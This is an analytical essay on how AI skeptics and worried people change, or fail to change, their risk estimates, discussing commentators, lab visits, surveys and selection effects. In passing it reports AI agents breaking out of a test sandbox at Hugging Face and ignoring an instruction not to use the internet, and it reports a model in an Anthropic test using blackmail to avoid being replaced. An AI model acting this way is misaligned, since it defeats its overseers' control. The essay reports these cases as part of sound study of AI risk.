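*My AI vibes are shifting* reports that its writer's P(doom) fell from 5% to about 1% over a couple of years in which AI improved greatly. The estimate was based on "vibes", and the post was written in about half an hour. It still calls AI a very serious issue. One reason it gives for the lower estimate, marked as uncertain, is that the cost of chips and energy may slow growth, though the writer had not done the calculation. A reader replied to ask how the listed considerations added up to a fall from 5% to 1%. That is a fair question,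 and it applies equally to people who raise their estimates fivefold based on a feeling.

Hinton puts the risk at 10% to 20% but says that anyone who gives such a figure is making a wild guess from gut feeling (Axios, *Here's how AI could kill us all*, 2026). A small change in such an estimate is therefore weak evidence that a person's reasoning has changed.

### Skeptics who stayed where they were

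LeCun remains as unworried about extinction as he was in 2019. When Fortune magazine asked him about the recent incidents, he said he had "zero concerns" (Constantin, 2026, *‘I think he’s completely deluded’*). He blamed the Hugging Face break-in on badly designed sandboxes, the closed environments meant to contain AI agents during tests, and said the agents had done exactly what people asked of them.

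LeCun's 2019 argument that intelligence brings no drive to dominate gives him a good reason to ignore benchmark scores, but he now also relies on claims about what AI can do and how fast it improves. In a lecture in Paris in September 2026, he said that large language models are very limited and do not lead to human-like intelligence (Alliancy, *les LLM ne mèneront pas vers une intelligence humaine*, 2026). In Seoul on 12 October, he called an AI takeover science fiction and said that AI improves gradually in many fields, so an all-powerful system cannot suddenly appear (박, *얀 르쿤 "AI 인류 지배는 공상과학"…개발 속도조절론에 반박*, 2026). He may still be right, but he has an interest in the failure of language models because his company, AMI Labs, is developing an alternative to them.

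Gary Marcus, an emeritus professor at New York University and a longtime critic of the AI industry, has given much the same reason for three years for not worrying much about human extinction from AI. In June 2023 he told reporters that he wasn't very concerned, at least for now, because the extinction scenarios were not concrete (Taipei Times, 2023). He worried more that companies were building systems they could not control well. In September 2026 Jacob Coxon, a former researcher at OpenAI and Anthropic, warned on television that humanity might not survive the next five years. Marcus (2026) replied in *No, Anderson Cooper, AI is not going to kill all humans* that superintelligent machines will presumably exist eventually, but that he had never seen a sophisticated account of how they would kill everyone.

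The incidents of 2026 do not refute Marcus, because poor control was already his main worry in 2023. However, his argument is only about human extinction, so it does not rule out a disaster that kills a tenth of humanity. His complaint that people worried about AI misunderstand war between people and machines also does not address Noah Smith's virus scenario, in which the motive comes from a human terrorist.

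Narayanan and Kapoor doubt that AI's effects will arrive quickly. In *AI as Normal Technology* they count even electricity and the internet as normal technologies, so the label does not mean that AI is unimportant. They distinguish progress in AI methods from building useful products, and both from the slow changes people make to use those products well. Each step can delay the next, especially where mistakes are dangerous and regulators demand evidence. In his slides for a World Bank conference, *AI as Normal Technology*, Narayanan estimates that AI's transformative effects will take decades. On catastrophic risk, he concludes that there is work to do "but we're on track". Kapoor's response to METR's results in November 2026 suggests that the year's progress had not changed his view of AI's weaknesses in open-ended work.

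The philosopher Carissa Véliz of the University of Oxford doubts forecasts of AI risk. In *If AI has a ‘10% chance’ of killing us all by 2030* (The Irish Times, 2026), she points to estimates that range from 0.38% to over 30% and concludes that nobody knows enough to make them very informative. A better AI model gives her no reason to change that opinion. She also thinks the superforecasters' low estimates are probably closer to the truth, but she needs a separate argument for that, because if the forecasts are worthless, they cannot show that the risk is low either.

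The table gives the main cases in which an earlier position is on record or in which the person later described it.

| Person | Earlier position | Later position | What they saw or cited | Belief that moved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Noah Smith | 2023: language models can only talk | Early 2026: fears AI-designed viruses | Coding agents | Catastrophe: up, no figure |
| Robins | Mid-2025: 3.38% | August 2026: 17.42% | New method, incidents, superforecasters' errors | Catastrophe: up |
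| Borretti | From memory: engineers will solve alignment and people will keep control | September 2026: extremely concerned | Misbehaving models, people deferring to AI | Expected impact and danger: up |
| Matthews | 2015: AI distracts from poverty | 2026: takes AI predictions seriously | AI progress, accurate forecasters | Timeline: earlier; priority: up |
| "In my bones" writer | From memory: 5% to 15% | September 2026: no figure | Hugging Face break-in | Timeline: earlier; priority: up |
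| "Vibes" writer | From memory: about 5% | About 1% | Several considerations, including the cost of growth | Catastrophe: down |
| LeCun | 2019: intelligence brings no drive to dominate | October 2026: no concern about extinction | Blames incidents on poor engineering | None |
| Marcus | June 2023: extinction scenarios not concrete | September 2026: still no convincing account | Warnings from laboratory staff | None |
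| Narayanan and Kapoor | April 2025: effects will take decades | November 2026: Kapoor unsurprised by AI's weaknesses | METR's tests of open-ended work | None |

### Good reasons to remain unmoved

LeCun's 2019 argument was about AI's motives, and Marcus asked for a concrete route to extinction. Because neither objection was about capability, better test scores cannot answer them, though evidence about motives or the route could.

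Someone can also accept the scores and doubt how much they matter at work. For example, Prospect reports that the Mayo Clinic uses more than 250 AI models, mostly in radiology, yet has hired 55% more radiologists since Hinton told people to stop training them. This supports Narayanan and Kapoor on how fast jobs disappear, but it has less to do with attacks or accidents.

Critics also object to the inference that AI is an ordinary technology because the change it brings is slow. *AI is not normal technology* accepts that AI's effects may be gradual at first but denies that this makes AI continuous with earlier inventions. *Is AI as normal technology a misnomer* objects that the label also has to cover a future in which AI can do large parts of most human jobs, which would be highly abnormal. Both are sound objections to the name. They do much less to weaken the claim that slow adoption gives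 people time to respond, which is the part of the argument that should affect a risk estimate.

Society may adapt, and Robins's one optimistic revision gives this some support, since he saw companies and officials react to incidents that had killed nobody. But he still gives only a 30% chance that people will recognise a misaligned AGI and stop it in time.

Current systems also mostly do what people want. LeCun said in Seoul that developers can tune language models not to give dangerous answers. The "in my bones" writer agrees that companies control their public models fairly well, but thinks the guardrails hide how little anyone knows about the underlying model. According to Axios, the 2026 International AI Safety Report judged that today's systems cannot cause humanity to lose control. A skeptic can reasonably rely on this evidence for the next year or two, but it is weaker evidence about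 2050, because a method that controls a weak system may fail on a much stronger one.

### Explanations that protect a failed forecast

The psychologist Philip Tetlock spent about two decades collecting forecasts from political experts. Some of them said beforehand how a failed forecast should affect their confidence. *Expert Political Judgment* (2005) reports that when their forecasts failed, they usually lowered their confidence much less than they had said they should. They explained the failures in ways that left their theories intact. Both sides of the AI debate can use the same explanations. The wording in the table is illustrative.

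| Defence | A skeptic might say | A concerned person might say |
|---|---|---|
| The conditions were not right | The agents escaped only because engineers built the sandbox badly. | Disaster did not come because people listened to us. |
| Only the timing was off | AI will hit a wall, just later than I expected. | AI will replace radiologists, just not yet. |
| It almost happened | The new model was nearly a flop. | The break-in was nearly a catastrophe. |
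| It was the right mistake | It is better to underestimate AI than to spread panic. | It is better to warn too early than too late. |
| Nobody can predict this | AI is too uncertain for anyone to forecast. | AI is too uncertain for anyone to forecast. |

Any of these explanations may be true. Dates are hard to predict, and some predicted disasters do nearly happen. Tetlock objected that experts used such explanations selectively. They often said they had almost been right when their forecasts failed, but seldom said they had almost been wrong when their forecasts succeeded.

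LeCun's explanation of the Hugging Face break-in is a version of the first defence. It has some support. The New Indian Express' *New warnings about the risks of AI to humanity* notes that people had disabled some guardrails in the OpenAI and Anthropic incidents. But if one agent dismissed an instruction not to use the internet, the agents did not all do exactly what people had asked. LeCun also says that many AI laboratories lack a basic grasp of cybersecurity. If he is right, calling the break-in preventable is not very reassuring, because the risk depends on the precautions laboratories actually take.

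Other people drew opposite lessons from the same incident. *Why I've changed my view on AI in the last 3 months* (2026) says that AI systems are already out of control, though its writer had previously agreed with most points of view on AI. Platformer's *A big week for AI denialism* accuses people of refusing to face the implications, and discloses that its writer's fiancé works at Anthropic. Rao's *Walter Mitty effects in AI incident* describes one camp that sees the birth of a machine civilisation and another that sees an ordinary security failure. The agents left more than 70,000 messages and files, too many for people to read in full, so each camp can find examples that support its view.

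### Moving the definition of intelligence

Skeptics can also avoid revising their views by deciding, after a machine solves a problem, that the problem never required intelligence. Douglas Hofstadter described this habit in *Gödel, Escher, Bach* (1979) and credited the computer scientist Larry Tesler with summarizing it as AI is whatever hasn't been done yet. Hofstadter also predicted in the book that a program able to beat anyone at chess would have to be generally intelligent. In 1997 IBM's Deep Blue, which could only play chess, beat the world champion, Garry Kasparov.

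It was right to revise the definition in that case, because people had thought that chess at the highest level needed general intelligence, and Deep Blue won without it. Revising the definition becomes an evasion when someone chooses a task as the test, sees a machine pass, and then chooses another test without admitting that the first one counted for anything.

LeCun said in Seoul that, apart from mathematics and software development, current AI only replays knowledge that people have already collected. He deserves credit for stating the exception, which may be an honest concession, but it is a large one because the agents used software to break into Hugging Face. A system that writes effective attack programs can do harm whether or not anyone calls it intelligent, so redefining intelligence does little to support skepticism about danger.

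### When the predicted harm does not appear

Concerned people should lower their estimates when harms they predicted fail to occur. Suppose a woman gives a 20% chance to the view that AI is heading for a serious loss of control. On that view, she thinks there is a 50% chance that AI will cause a disaster with at least a thousand deaths by the end of 2030, and otherwise only a 5% chance. If 2030 ends without such a disaster, Bayes' rule gives

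(0.2 × 0.5) / (0.2 × 0.5 + 0.8 × 0.95) = 11.6%.

She should therefore cut her estimate from 20% to about 12%. If she stays at 20% and says the disaster has only been delayed, she is doing the same thing as a skeptic who keeps pushing back the date when AI progress will stall.

She might reply that the real danger comes suddenly, with no smaller disasters beforehand. The quiet years would then not be evidence either way. But she cannot also treat the Hugging Face break-in as the warning she had always expected, because if an incident raises her estimate of the risk, a long period without incidents has to lower it.

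Robins argues that the absence of past extinctions is no evidence of safety, because people can observe only a world in which they have survived. Even if he is right, his argument does not apply to lesser harms. Many people would survive a power grid failure or an epidemic with a million deaths and could record it, so forecasts of such events can count against the people who made them if the events don't happen.

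Some people who are concerned about AI risk have withdrawn predictions that failed, as Hinton did with his prediction about radiologists. That prediction was about jobs, so its failure is little evidence about extinction, but it counts against his judgement of how quickly a capable system replaces people. Coxon's warning about the next five years will become testable in the same way, although a single period without disaster will not refute someone who gave disaster only a 10% chance.

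### What a written commitment settles

Without an earlier record, it is hard to tell whether a skeptic whose views haven't changed is being consistent or making excuses. Narayanan and Kapoor left a useful record at a time when the news favoured them. OpenAI's release of GPT-5 in August 2025 disappointed many people, who then became interested in *AI as Normal Technology*. That September, in *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology*, Narayanan and Kapoor told these readers that they might not have understood the thesis. They also asked how reliable a person's evidence had been if one product could change their view of where AI is going.

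They did not count one disappointing model in 2025 as confirmation of their thesis about decades, so they are entitled to keep it after one impressive model in 2026. Many others have been less steady. The policy writer Dean Ball, quoted by Zvi in *AI #162*, thought many influential Americans had genuinely changed their minds about AI progress in 2026, but he expected the belief that AI is hitting a wall to return with the next apparent disappointment.

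The rule justifies Narayanan and Kapoor in discounting single releases, but not a long run of results in the same direction. In their April 2025 essay, they also made the more specific prediction that AI would not do meaningfully better than trained people at forecasting political events such as elections, especially when those people work in teams with simple software. They predicted the same for persuading people to act against their own interests. These predictions matter to their case for safety because a system far better than people at foresight and persuasion would be harder to keep under human control.

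The Hindustan Times has since reported that AI beats some of the best human forecasters. This does not yet settle the first prediction, which allowed people to work in teams and use software. But if AI clearly beats such teams at forecasting elections, Narayanan and Kapoor will have to accept that the prediction failed and trust their argument about control less. They could still defend their claim that adoption is slow, because they gave separate reasons for it. If they said instead that forecasting had never mattered, they would be retreating from their own essay.

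## What direct contact does: own use, demonstrations, talks and laboratory visits

A skeptic visiting a frontier AI laboratory may try a model that the public can't use, watch a prepared demonstration, see internal results and meet people who believe they are building something momentous. If she leaves more worried, it is hard to tell which of these worried her. Nobody appears to have published a controlled study of laboratory visits, but researchers have studied some of these experiences in other settings, and several visitors have described what they saw.

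### The parts of a visit

The table separates evidence about AI from things that could persuade a visitor whether or not AI is dangerous.

| Part of the visit | Beliefs it could change | Evidence about AI | Persuasion without evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Using a strong or unreleased model | Timeline, expected impact | How the model does on the visitor's own problems | Fluent, confident answers |
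| Staged demonstration | Timeline; also probability of catastrophe if the model misbehaves | That the behaviour can happen | The hosts chose the example |
| Internal results | Timeline, probability of catastrophe | How often models succeed, fail or misbehave | The visitor can't see what the hosts left out |
| Conversation with staff | All, especially probability of catastrophe and priority | Arguments, and what staff know from their work | Sincerity and shared conviction |
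| Being a guest | Priority, trust in the company | Almost none | Gratitude, and the flattery of being consulted |

Visitors can choose the test only when they use a model themselves. Internal results may be better evidence, because they can cover many attempts and include the failures, but few visitors see enough of them to judge. METR's investigators had far more time and access at Anthropic than a guest on a two-day visit, who mostly sees what the staff choose to show.

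In *What Is Claude?*, Gideon Lewis-Kraus describes how little a journalist could see at Anthropic's headquarters. The company closed eight of its ten floors to outsiders, and someone escorted him even to the bathroom. In the lunchroom he could watch Claude, Anthropic's AI model, run a small shop from a fridge. Claude sent money to a payment account it had made up, and wrote that it had visited its business partner in person at the address of the cartoon family the Simpsons. An accidental sale of tungsten cubes cut the shop's net worth by 17% in one day.

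Anthropic was clearly willing to let a visitor see its model fail. But Lewis-Kraus first visited in May 2025. Anyone who still judged AI by the model's failure with that fridge in late 2026 would be relying on good evidence about a model Anthropic had replaced long before.

### Mathematicians who tested the models

The best-documented meeting of this kind took place in May 2025, when Epoch AI brought about thirty mathematicians to Berkeley, California, to write problems that they could solve but OpenAI's model o4-mini could not. The meeting was much like a laboratory visit, since the guests worked with a strong model for two days, Epoch covered their travel, and they could see one another's reactions.

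Scientific American's *At Secret Math Meeting, Researchers Struggle to Outsmart AI* focuses mainly on Ken Ono of the University of Virginia, who gave the model a problem he thought experts would recognise as an open question in number theory. It read the related literature, practised on a simpler version and reached a correct solution in about ten minutes. Ono called this kind of reasoning frightening, and he had been telling colleagues that it was a grave mistake to say general AI would never come.

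Ono also worked for Epoch as a consultant, so he was not an ordinary guest. But Epoch paid $7,500 for each problem the model failed to solve, which gave the participants a reason to look for its weaknesses. The group eventually found ten such problems.

Aravind Asok, a mathematician at the University of Southern California, came away much less impressed with claims about the models. Asok (2025) says in *Mathematicians interact with AI, July 2025 update* that the models got some correct answers by solving a much simpler problem that happened to have the same answer, and that he would have failed a student for doing this in an exam. The models showed no aptitude for geometric reasoning and, even with hints, could not solve combinatorics problems that needed several steps and some ingenuity. The groups also passed around stories of solved problems, which created what Asok calls an echo effect.

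Both accounts of what happened in Berkeley may be accurate, because Ono describes one striking success while Asok describes results across several fields. They disagree more about what to expect next. Asok thought the models would probably keep improving but advised caution about predicting how good they would become at research. A year later, an unreleased OpenAI model disproved the unit distance conjecture, a long-standing question about how dots can be arranged on a plane. The Washington Post's *This may be the first academic profession to see its work taken* (2026) reports that many mathematicians consider this the first major breakthrough by AI. Ono's alarm anticipated that year's progress better than Asok's caution did.

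Daniel Litt of the University of Toronto changed his assessment of AI's mathematical ability within months. According to The Algorithmic Bridge, he judged in January 2026 that the models were roughly at the level of contest problems. In February, a challenge called First Proof gave AI systems ten research-level questions that were unlikely to have appeared in their training data. The systems solved more than half, with varying amounts of human help. Quanta Magazine's *The AI Revolution in Math Has Arrived* (2026) quotes him as saying, "It's very likely that this technology is bigger than the computer."

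In August, Litt gave a talk called "The End of Mathematics" to about 40 mathematicians at OpenAI's offices. His worst case was that AI would produce so much advanced research that human expertise would disappear. He thought this unlikely, and it would be a loss to civilisation rather than a disaster that kills people. Other participants were also concerned about their profession. Bryna Kra of Northwestern University told The Washington Post that mathematics is about understanding results as well as proving them, and Melanie Matchett Wood of Harvard said the best models explain the easy parts of a proof at length and rush through the hard ones.

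Months of close contact with improving models therefore greatly changed Litt's view of AI's impact, but he reported no change in his estimate of long-term risk. There may have been more talk of danger at the meeting than the public accounts suggest, since Schneier points out in *No, AI Doesn't Mean the End of Mathematics* that it was off the record. One of its organisers, Jacob Tsimerman, had just won the Fields Medal, the highest prize in mathematics, and was leaving his university to work on AI safety at OpenAI. He considers AI safety the most important issue of our time, according to BetaKit's *U of T professor Jacob Tsimerman, who won math's highest prize*. So the guests heard from a respected colleague who was already concerned, as well as seeing what AI could do.

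### Experiments with chatbots

Mathematicians who accept such invitations are often already interested in AI. Choosing at random who uses a model would avoid that problem. No published experiment appears to have done this and then measured people's views on timelines or long-term risk, but two recent studies come fairly close.

In *DeliberationBench* (2026), people rated policy proposals on one of twelve topics, assigned at random. Half the topics were about how humans interact with chatbots. Some people then discussed their topic with a chatbot, while a control group chatted with it about travel. The researchers chose this control because talking to a chatbot might itself change what people think about AI. The choice makes sense for measuring the effect of discussing policy, but because both groups used a chatbot, comparing them cannot show how using one affects a skeptic's views.

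The studies in *A light-touch AI literacy intervention helps protect against AI political persuasion* (2026) have the same limitation. Participants reported how much they trusted AI before and after talking to a model that tried to change their opinion on a topic. Randomly chosen participants received a warning first, but everyone talked to the model, so there was no comparison group without that contact.

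Trust would be a poor substitute for a risk estimate in any case. *Large Language Models in the UK* (2026) found that 77% of respondents were enthusiastic about the benefits of chatbots and 70% were worried about the risks. At least 47% must have felt both, so measuring only enthusiasm would reveal little about how worried people were. Those worries may also have had nothing to do with extinction.

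### Demonstrations designed to alarm

In an Anthropic test, a model in an invented company threatened to expose an executive's affair to stop him from replacing it. A member of Anthropic's alignment team told Lewis-Kraus that the team ran the blackmail exercise to have something to describe to policymakers. They wanted results "visceral enough to land with people" who had never thought about the risk (quoted in Willison, 2026).

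The model did make the threat, regardless of the researchers' wish to persuade. But a visitor who sees only the most alarming result needs to know how hard the researchers had to look for it.

Suppose that researchers try 50 scenarios on a model and then show visitors a case in which it misbehaved. A dangerous model misbehaves in 10% of scenarios and a safer one in 2%, independently each time. The chance of finding at least one alarming case is

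1 − 0.9⁵⁰ = 99.5% for the dangerous model, and

1 − 0.98⁵⁰ = 63.6% for the safer one.

The demonstration is only about 1.6 times as likely if the model is dangerous as if it is not. A skeptic who thought there was a 1% chance that the model was dangerous should therefore raise her estimate to 1.6%. If she had picked one scenario at random and seen the same misbehaviour, the evidence would be five times as likely with the dangerous model, and her estimate should rise to almost 5%. Visitors can largely avoid the problem by asking how many scenarios the researchers tried and in how many the model misbehaved. The same question is useful when a company demonstrates its successes.

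### A talk about extinction

The closest thing to a measurement of how a visit might affect risk estimates comes from a public lecture at Harvard in March 2026. Nate Soares, who co-wrote *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, spoke for 13 minutes on why advanced AI could wipe out humanity. Greg Kestin, who teaches physics at Harvard, then questioned him for about 35 minutes and raised counterarguments, after which the audience asked questions.

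*Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (Kestin and Soares, 2026) reports the answers of 89 people who completed a survey both before and after the event. They chose one of seven ranges for the probability that AI will cause human extinction or a similarly permanent and severe loss of human power. The mean, calculated from the midpoints of the ranges, rose from 50.5% to 56.9%. Of the 35 people who changed their answer, 29 raised their estimate and six lowered it.

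| Earlier familiarity with the arguments | People | Went up | Went down | Mean change (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A little | 15 | 60% | 0% | +12 |
| Moderate | 31 | 39% | 10% | +10 |
| A great deal | 32 | 22% | 3% | +3 |
| Expert (self-described) | 10 | 0% | 20% | −4 |

One more person had heard nothing about the subject before. The fall among experts comes from two people, so it may well be chance.

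Newcomers presumably moved most because people who already knew the arguments had taken them into account. A skeptic who has considered the case for danger is more like the people in the table's bottom two rows than those in the top row, so the 12-point rise is weak evidence of how skeptics would react. The pattern may also look clearer than it was, because Kestin and Soares asked about familiarity only after the event, and people who found the talk eye-opening may have decided that they had known little before.

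The audience can't have included many skeptics, since 57% of respondents already put the risk at 40% or higher before the talk. Respondents also had to assume that AI companies would proceed largely unimpeded, so an attendee who expected governments to intervene could answer 70% and still think the overall risk was much lower.

The study tested the effect of an argument, since Soares presented no new AI system. It also had no control group. Some attendees may have felt they were expected to give a higher number after such a talk, although the survey was anonymous. Agreement that reducing the risk should be a global priority rose too, from 93% to 96%, and strong agreement rose from 73% to 85%. Newcomers also became noticeably more confident in their estimates, though an hour with one speaker may not justify that.

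### Experts who had not heard the arguments

Many AI experts don't know the basic ideas behind the argument that AI is dangerous, and experts who don't know them tend to worry less. In *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, Field (2025) surveyed 111 people, mostly academic researchers, of the about 1,090 he contacted. He asked about instrumental convergence, among other ideas. This is the claim that AI systems with very different goals would tend to pursue some of the same sub-goals, such as staying in operation. 21% knew it well or fairly well, while 63% had never heard of it or had heard only the name.

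The more familiar people were with instrumental convergence, the less they agreed that catastrophic risks from AI are overstated. The correlation was −0.23, so familiarity accounts for only about 5% of the variation in their answers. Some other differences were larger. Among people who knew about scalable oversight, the problem of supervising AI systems more capable than their supervisors, 15% agreed that we can always just turn off a badly behaved AI, compared with 41% of the rest.

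Field suggests that some skepticism comes from not knowing the research. That is possible, but people who are already worried also have more reason to read about AI safety, which would produce the same correlation. A person's job could also explain both their knowledge and their worry. About 9% of the respondents were safety researchers, most of them recruited through a fellowship on AI safety. They know the vocabulary because they use it at work, and they were far less likely than the others to call the risks overstated. About ten such people could produce a good part of a correlation this small.

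The same survey randomly gave each participant one of four short readings. Three warned about the dangers of technology, including one by the computer scientist Stuart Russell, and the fourth was an ordinary news article about AI safety that did not mention extinction. Concern rose slightly afterwards, but not by enough to rule out chance. One participant objected that the text extrapolated "naively from a graph".

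Field takes the small changes as a sign that experts hold settled worldviews and may be defensive about them. But only 87 people got past the readings, about 22 for each text, and groups that small could reveal only a large effect. The result also fits poorly with his suggestion that unfamiliarity causes skepticism, since reading the arguments should then reduce it, unless five minutes of reading is too little.

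Longer conversations may have more effect. In February and March 2022, Vael Gates interviewed 97 AI researchers for 40 to 60 minutes each and discussed two arguments that AI could be dangerous. One was that highly intelligent systems will fail to do exactly what their designers intended, and the other was that they will have an incentive to avoid being switched off. Five to six months later, 51% of those who took part in the follow-up said the interview had had a lasting effect on their beliefs, and 15% said it had led them to do something new at work.

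Those figures are high for a single conversation, but a "lasting effect" might mean that someone became more worried, less worried or just better informed. There was no comparison group, and people may overstate a conversation's influence when the interviewer is the one asking. During the interviews, 24 of 58 researchers said that they had changed their mind about something. Gates tended not to ask people who seemed very unlikely to have changed their minds, which inflates the share. Researchers who thought AGI would never happen rarely reported a change of mind. Someone who doubts that AGI is possible has little reason to be moved by an argument about what it would do, and the interviews took place before ChatGPT had given such skeptics much cause to reconsider.

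### Guests of a worried company

At a laboratory, unlike at a lecture, visitors talk with the people building the technology. When the journalist Kevin Roose visited Anthropic in 2023, he expected to hear about polite chatbots that tutor students and help scientists cure diseases. In *Anthropic's Claude Is Competing With ChatGPT. Even Its Builders Fear AI*, he writes that the staff were "more interested in scaring me". Some compared themselves to Robert Oppenheimer, who led the laboratory that designed the atomic bomb, and a history of the bomb project was popular among employees.

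Staff who work with unreleased models know things that a visitor doesn't, so their fear is some evidence that the danger is real. But it is weaker evidence than the number of frightened staff suggests. Manthorpe's *Notes on Anthropic* describes the company as "a company with Beliefs" and says its corporate culture is unusually strong, even for a technology company. Employees who read the same books and discuss the same worries over lunch don't form their views independently, and some of them probably joined because they were already worried.

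In 2026, Anthropic invited groups of religious thinkers to discuss how Claude should behave. Donald Sweeting, a former president of Colorado Christian University, attended a two-day summit. In The Gazette's *Behind the AI curtain at Anthropic*, he writes that he found thoughtful, morally serious people but left "deeply unsettled". He was disturbed that such careful people did not fully understand the systems they were building. He also worried about cyberattacks, lost jobs and the concentration of power. His greatest worry was how AI will shape the way people learn, think and understand themselves.

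Sweeting gives no estimate of the risk, before or after, and does not describe himself as a former skeptic or mention testing an unreleased model. He was unsettled largely by what he heard in conversation, including the admission that nobody fully understands the models, which is relevant to the danger however capable they are.

Other guests talked mainly about the company. The Decoder's *Anthropic seeks advice from Christian leaders on Claude's moral and spiritual behavior* reports that the priest Brendan McGuire and the philosopher Meghan Sullivan came away convinced that Anthropic's interest was genuine. In Scientific American's *The pope is warning about AI*, Brian Patrick Green, who directs technology ethics at a centre at Santa Clara University, says that the company was not using religion to improve its image, although some sessions were awkward and participants weren't sure what would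 happen with their advice. Carissa Véliz doubts that outsiders should try to judge sincerity and would rather look at what the company does and what its business model rewards.

Véliz's test is better for estimating risk, because sincere people can still build something dangerous. Trust in the staff can also raise or lower a visitor's estimate. After the same two-day visit, one person may lower her estimate because she thinks such careful people will probably keep their models under control. Another may raise hers, reasoning that the problem must be harder than she thought if people this careful are frightened. Both could change their estimates without learning anything new about what the models can do.

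## How selection can create the appearance of changed minds

Visitors can describe a laboratory honestly and still mislead readers about how often visits change people's minds. Skeptics pass through several filters before the public hears from them, and those most open to changing their minds may be the most likely to get through. This is a selection effect, a difference caused by who enters, stays in or reports from a group rather than by what happens to them there. Selection can also hide real changes of mind.

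### From invitation to published account

| Filter | Who controls it | What they may gain |
|---|---|---|
| Being invited | The laboratory | Advice, credibility, friendly coverage |
| Accepting | The skeptic | Access, a fee, something to write about |
| Staying in touch | Both | A useful contact for the laboratory, continued access for the visitor |
| Changing her mind or not | The skeptic, under the influence of hosts, friends and news | A more accurate view, or one that fits her company better |
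| Publishing an account | The visitor and an editor | Attention for the visitor, readers for the press |

Outsiders generally can't see whom a laboratory considered inviting but didn't. Laboratories have reasons to prefer influential and courteous guests, since a hostile one may publish something damaging. The guests whose visits are public were certainly not a random sample of skeptics. Anthropic invited religious thinkers for their advice, and Ken Ono already worked for Epoch AI.

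A company looking for investors may also hope that its guests find its model astonishing, while one facing regulation may hope that they find its staff careful. Neither gains much from a guest who leaves expecting extinction, though a company that wants stricter rules for the whole industry might. The choice of guests therefore probably inflates reports that AI is impressive, but it could inflate or reduce reports of danger.

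Skeptics who already suspect they are wrong have more reason to give up two days for a company visit than those who regard AI as mostly hype. Afterwards, visitors who found the models disappointing may ignore the company's next email, and the company may stop writing to them. Follow-up studies have the same problem. In Vael Gates's follow-up, 51% of the researchers reported a lasting effect from their interview, but that figure covers only those who responded again. Researchers who had forgotten the conversation presumably had less reason to reply.

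Surprising reactions are more likely to be published. The best-known press report on the Berkeley mathematics meeting focused on Ono, who was alarmed, while Aravind Asok's much cooler verdict is public because he wrote it up himself. A publicly skeptical visitor who changes her mind also has something to explain, while one whose view stays the same may see no need to write anything. Famous critics are an exception, because editors will print their views whether or not those views have changed.

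### A year in which visits have no effect

Suppose that of 1,000 skeptics, 200 are open to revising their views and 800 are firm. Over a year, 30% of the open skeptics and 2% of the firm ones become more worried about AI, whether or not they visit a laboratory. However, 25% of the open skeptics accept an invitation to visit, compared with 2.5% of the firm ones.

| | Open | Firm | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
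| Visitors | 50 | 20 | 70 |
| Visitors who become more worried | 15 | 0.4 | 15.4 |
| Everyone else | 150 | 780 | 930 |
| Others who become more worried | 45 | 15.6 | 60.6 |

On average, 15.4 of the 70 visitors (22%) become more worried, compared with 60.6 of the 930 others (6.5%). A researcher comparing the two groups might conclude that a visit more than triples a skeptic's chance of becoming more worried, even though it has no effect. The difference disappears if she compares open visitors with open non-visitors, since 30% of each group become more worried. But she can't directly tell who is open and who is firm, and people's descriptions of themselves may be a poor guide.

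Suppose half of the visitors who changed their minds publish an account, but only a tenth of those who didn't. That gives 7.7 accounts of a changed mind and about 5.5 of an unchanged one, so 59% of the published accounts describe a change, although only 7.6% of all 1,000 skeptics changed their minds.

Skeptics in the Forecasting Research Institute's (FRI's) 2023 study said that a change of view among their peers would shift their own views, so these accounts could influence other people. A skeptic who learns about her peers mainly from published accounts could become more worried even if the visits those accounts describe persuaded nobody.

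Selection can also make visits look reassuring. Suppose the laboratory mostly attracts prominent, confident critics, so that 25% of the firm skeptics accept and only 2.5% of the open ones do. Of the 205 visitors, 2.7% become more worried, compared with 8.9% of the other 795 skeptics. The visits still have no effect, but they seem to prevent worry. Without knowing who accepted and why, nobody can tell the direction of the bias from the visitors' accounts.

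### Converts who no longer count as skeptics

When a skeptic becomes worried, people usually stop calling her a skeptic. This can make a real change invisible. Suppose that ten skeptics each put the long-term risk at 0.1%, and ten concerned people put it at 20% on average. One skeptic raises her estimate to 5% and joins the concerned group. The nine remaining skeptics still average 0.1%, while the concerned group's average falls to

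(10 × 20% + 5%) / 11 = 18.6%.

One person has become fifty times as worried and nobody has become less worried, yet the skeptics look unchanged and the concerned group looks less worried.

Over time, the departures also make the remaining skeptics look more stubborn. In the example of the 1,000 skeptics, 76 become more worried in the first year. If they all leave the group, the share who are open falls from 20% to 15%. If the same rates continue and nobody returns, 243 of the original 1,000 will have changed their minds after five years, and only about 34 of the remaining 757 will be open. In the sixth year, 3.2% of the group will change their minds, compared with 7.6% in the first. A journalist who then asked well-known skeptics whether AI's progress had changed their views would hear "no" from nearly everyone, although almost a quarter of the original group had become more worried.

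A sample of skeptics recruited today can miss people who have already changed their minds. In 2015, Dylan Matthews would have belonged in any sample of people who doubted that AI risk deserved much attention. He now works for an organisation that funds work on it, so a researcher recruiting skeptics today would exclude him. FRI's 2023 study avoided this problem because its participants stayed in the groups they had joined at the start. Lists of prominent skeptics are usually compiled after some people have stopped being skeptics, so they leave those people out.

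### Concerned people and laboratory staff

People who are worried about AI leave their group too. Someone who stops believing that AI could kill everyone has less reason to work on AI safety, attend its conferences or write on its forums. If she leaves, the people who stay are as worried as before. Both camps can therefore look as if their views never change, even if members of each change their minds every year.

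People choose to work at AI laboratories partly because of what they believe. Few people apply for jobs building AI if they think it is hype or that building it is indefensible. If nearly everyone at a laboratory expects AI to become enormously powerful, that agreement partly reflects who applied. The effect of selection on their estimates of danger is less clear. A company known for its concern about AI risk, such as Anthropic, attracts worried people, but the most worried may turn down the job or quit.

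Jacob Coxon quit Anthropic in early September 2026. According to NDTV's *Will AI End Humanity?*, he said he left because the people building AI sincerely believe it could kill everyone by the end of the decade. His resignation drew public attention to an alarming opinion, but it also removed a worried person from Anthropic's staff. Staff surveys taken just before and just after he left would have shown a tiny fall in concern, even if nobody had changed their mind.

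NDTV also reports that many of Coxon's colleagues and other researchers have since expressed similar views. They may have become more worried that month, perhaps because of the summer's incidents. Or they may have felt this way for years and found it easier to speak once he had, which can look exactly like a change of mind. Portfolio presents the AI Impacts surveys as evidence that such fears are not new, since researchers were reporting them long before the autumn's almost daily warnings. But the surveys cover a much wider group than laboratory staff, so they can't show what Coxon's colleagues used to think.

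### Researchers who did not answer

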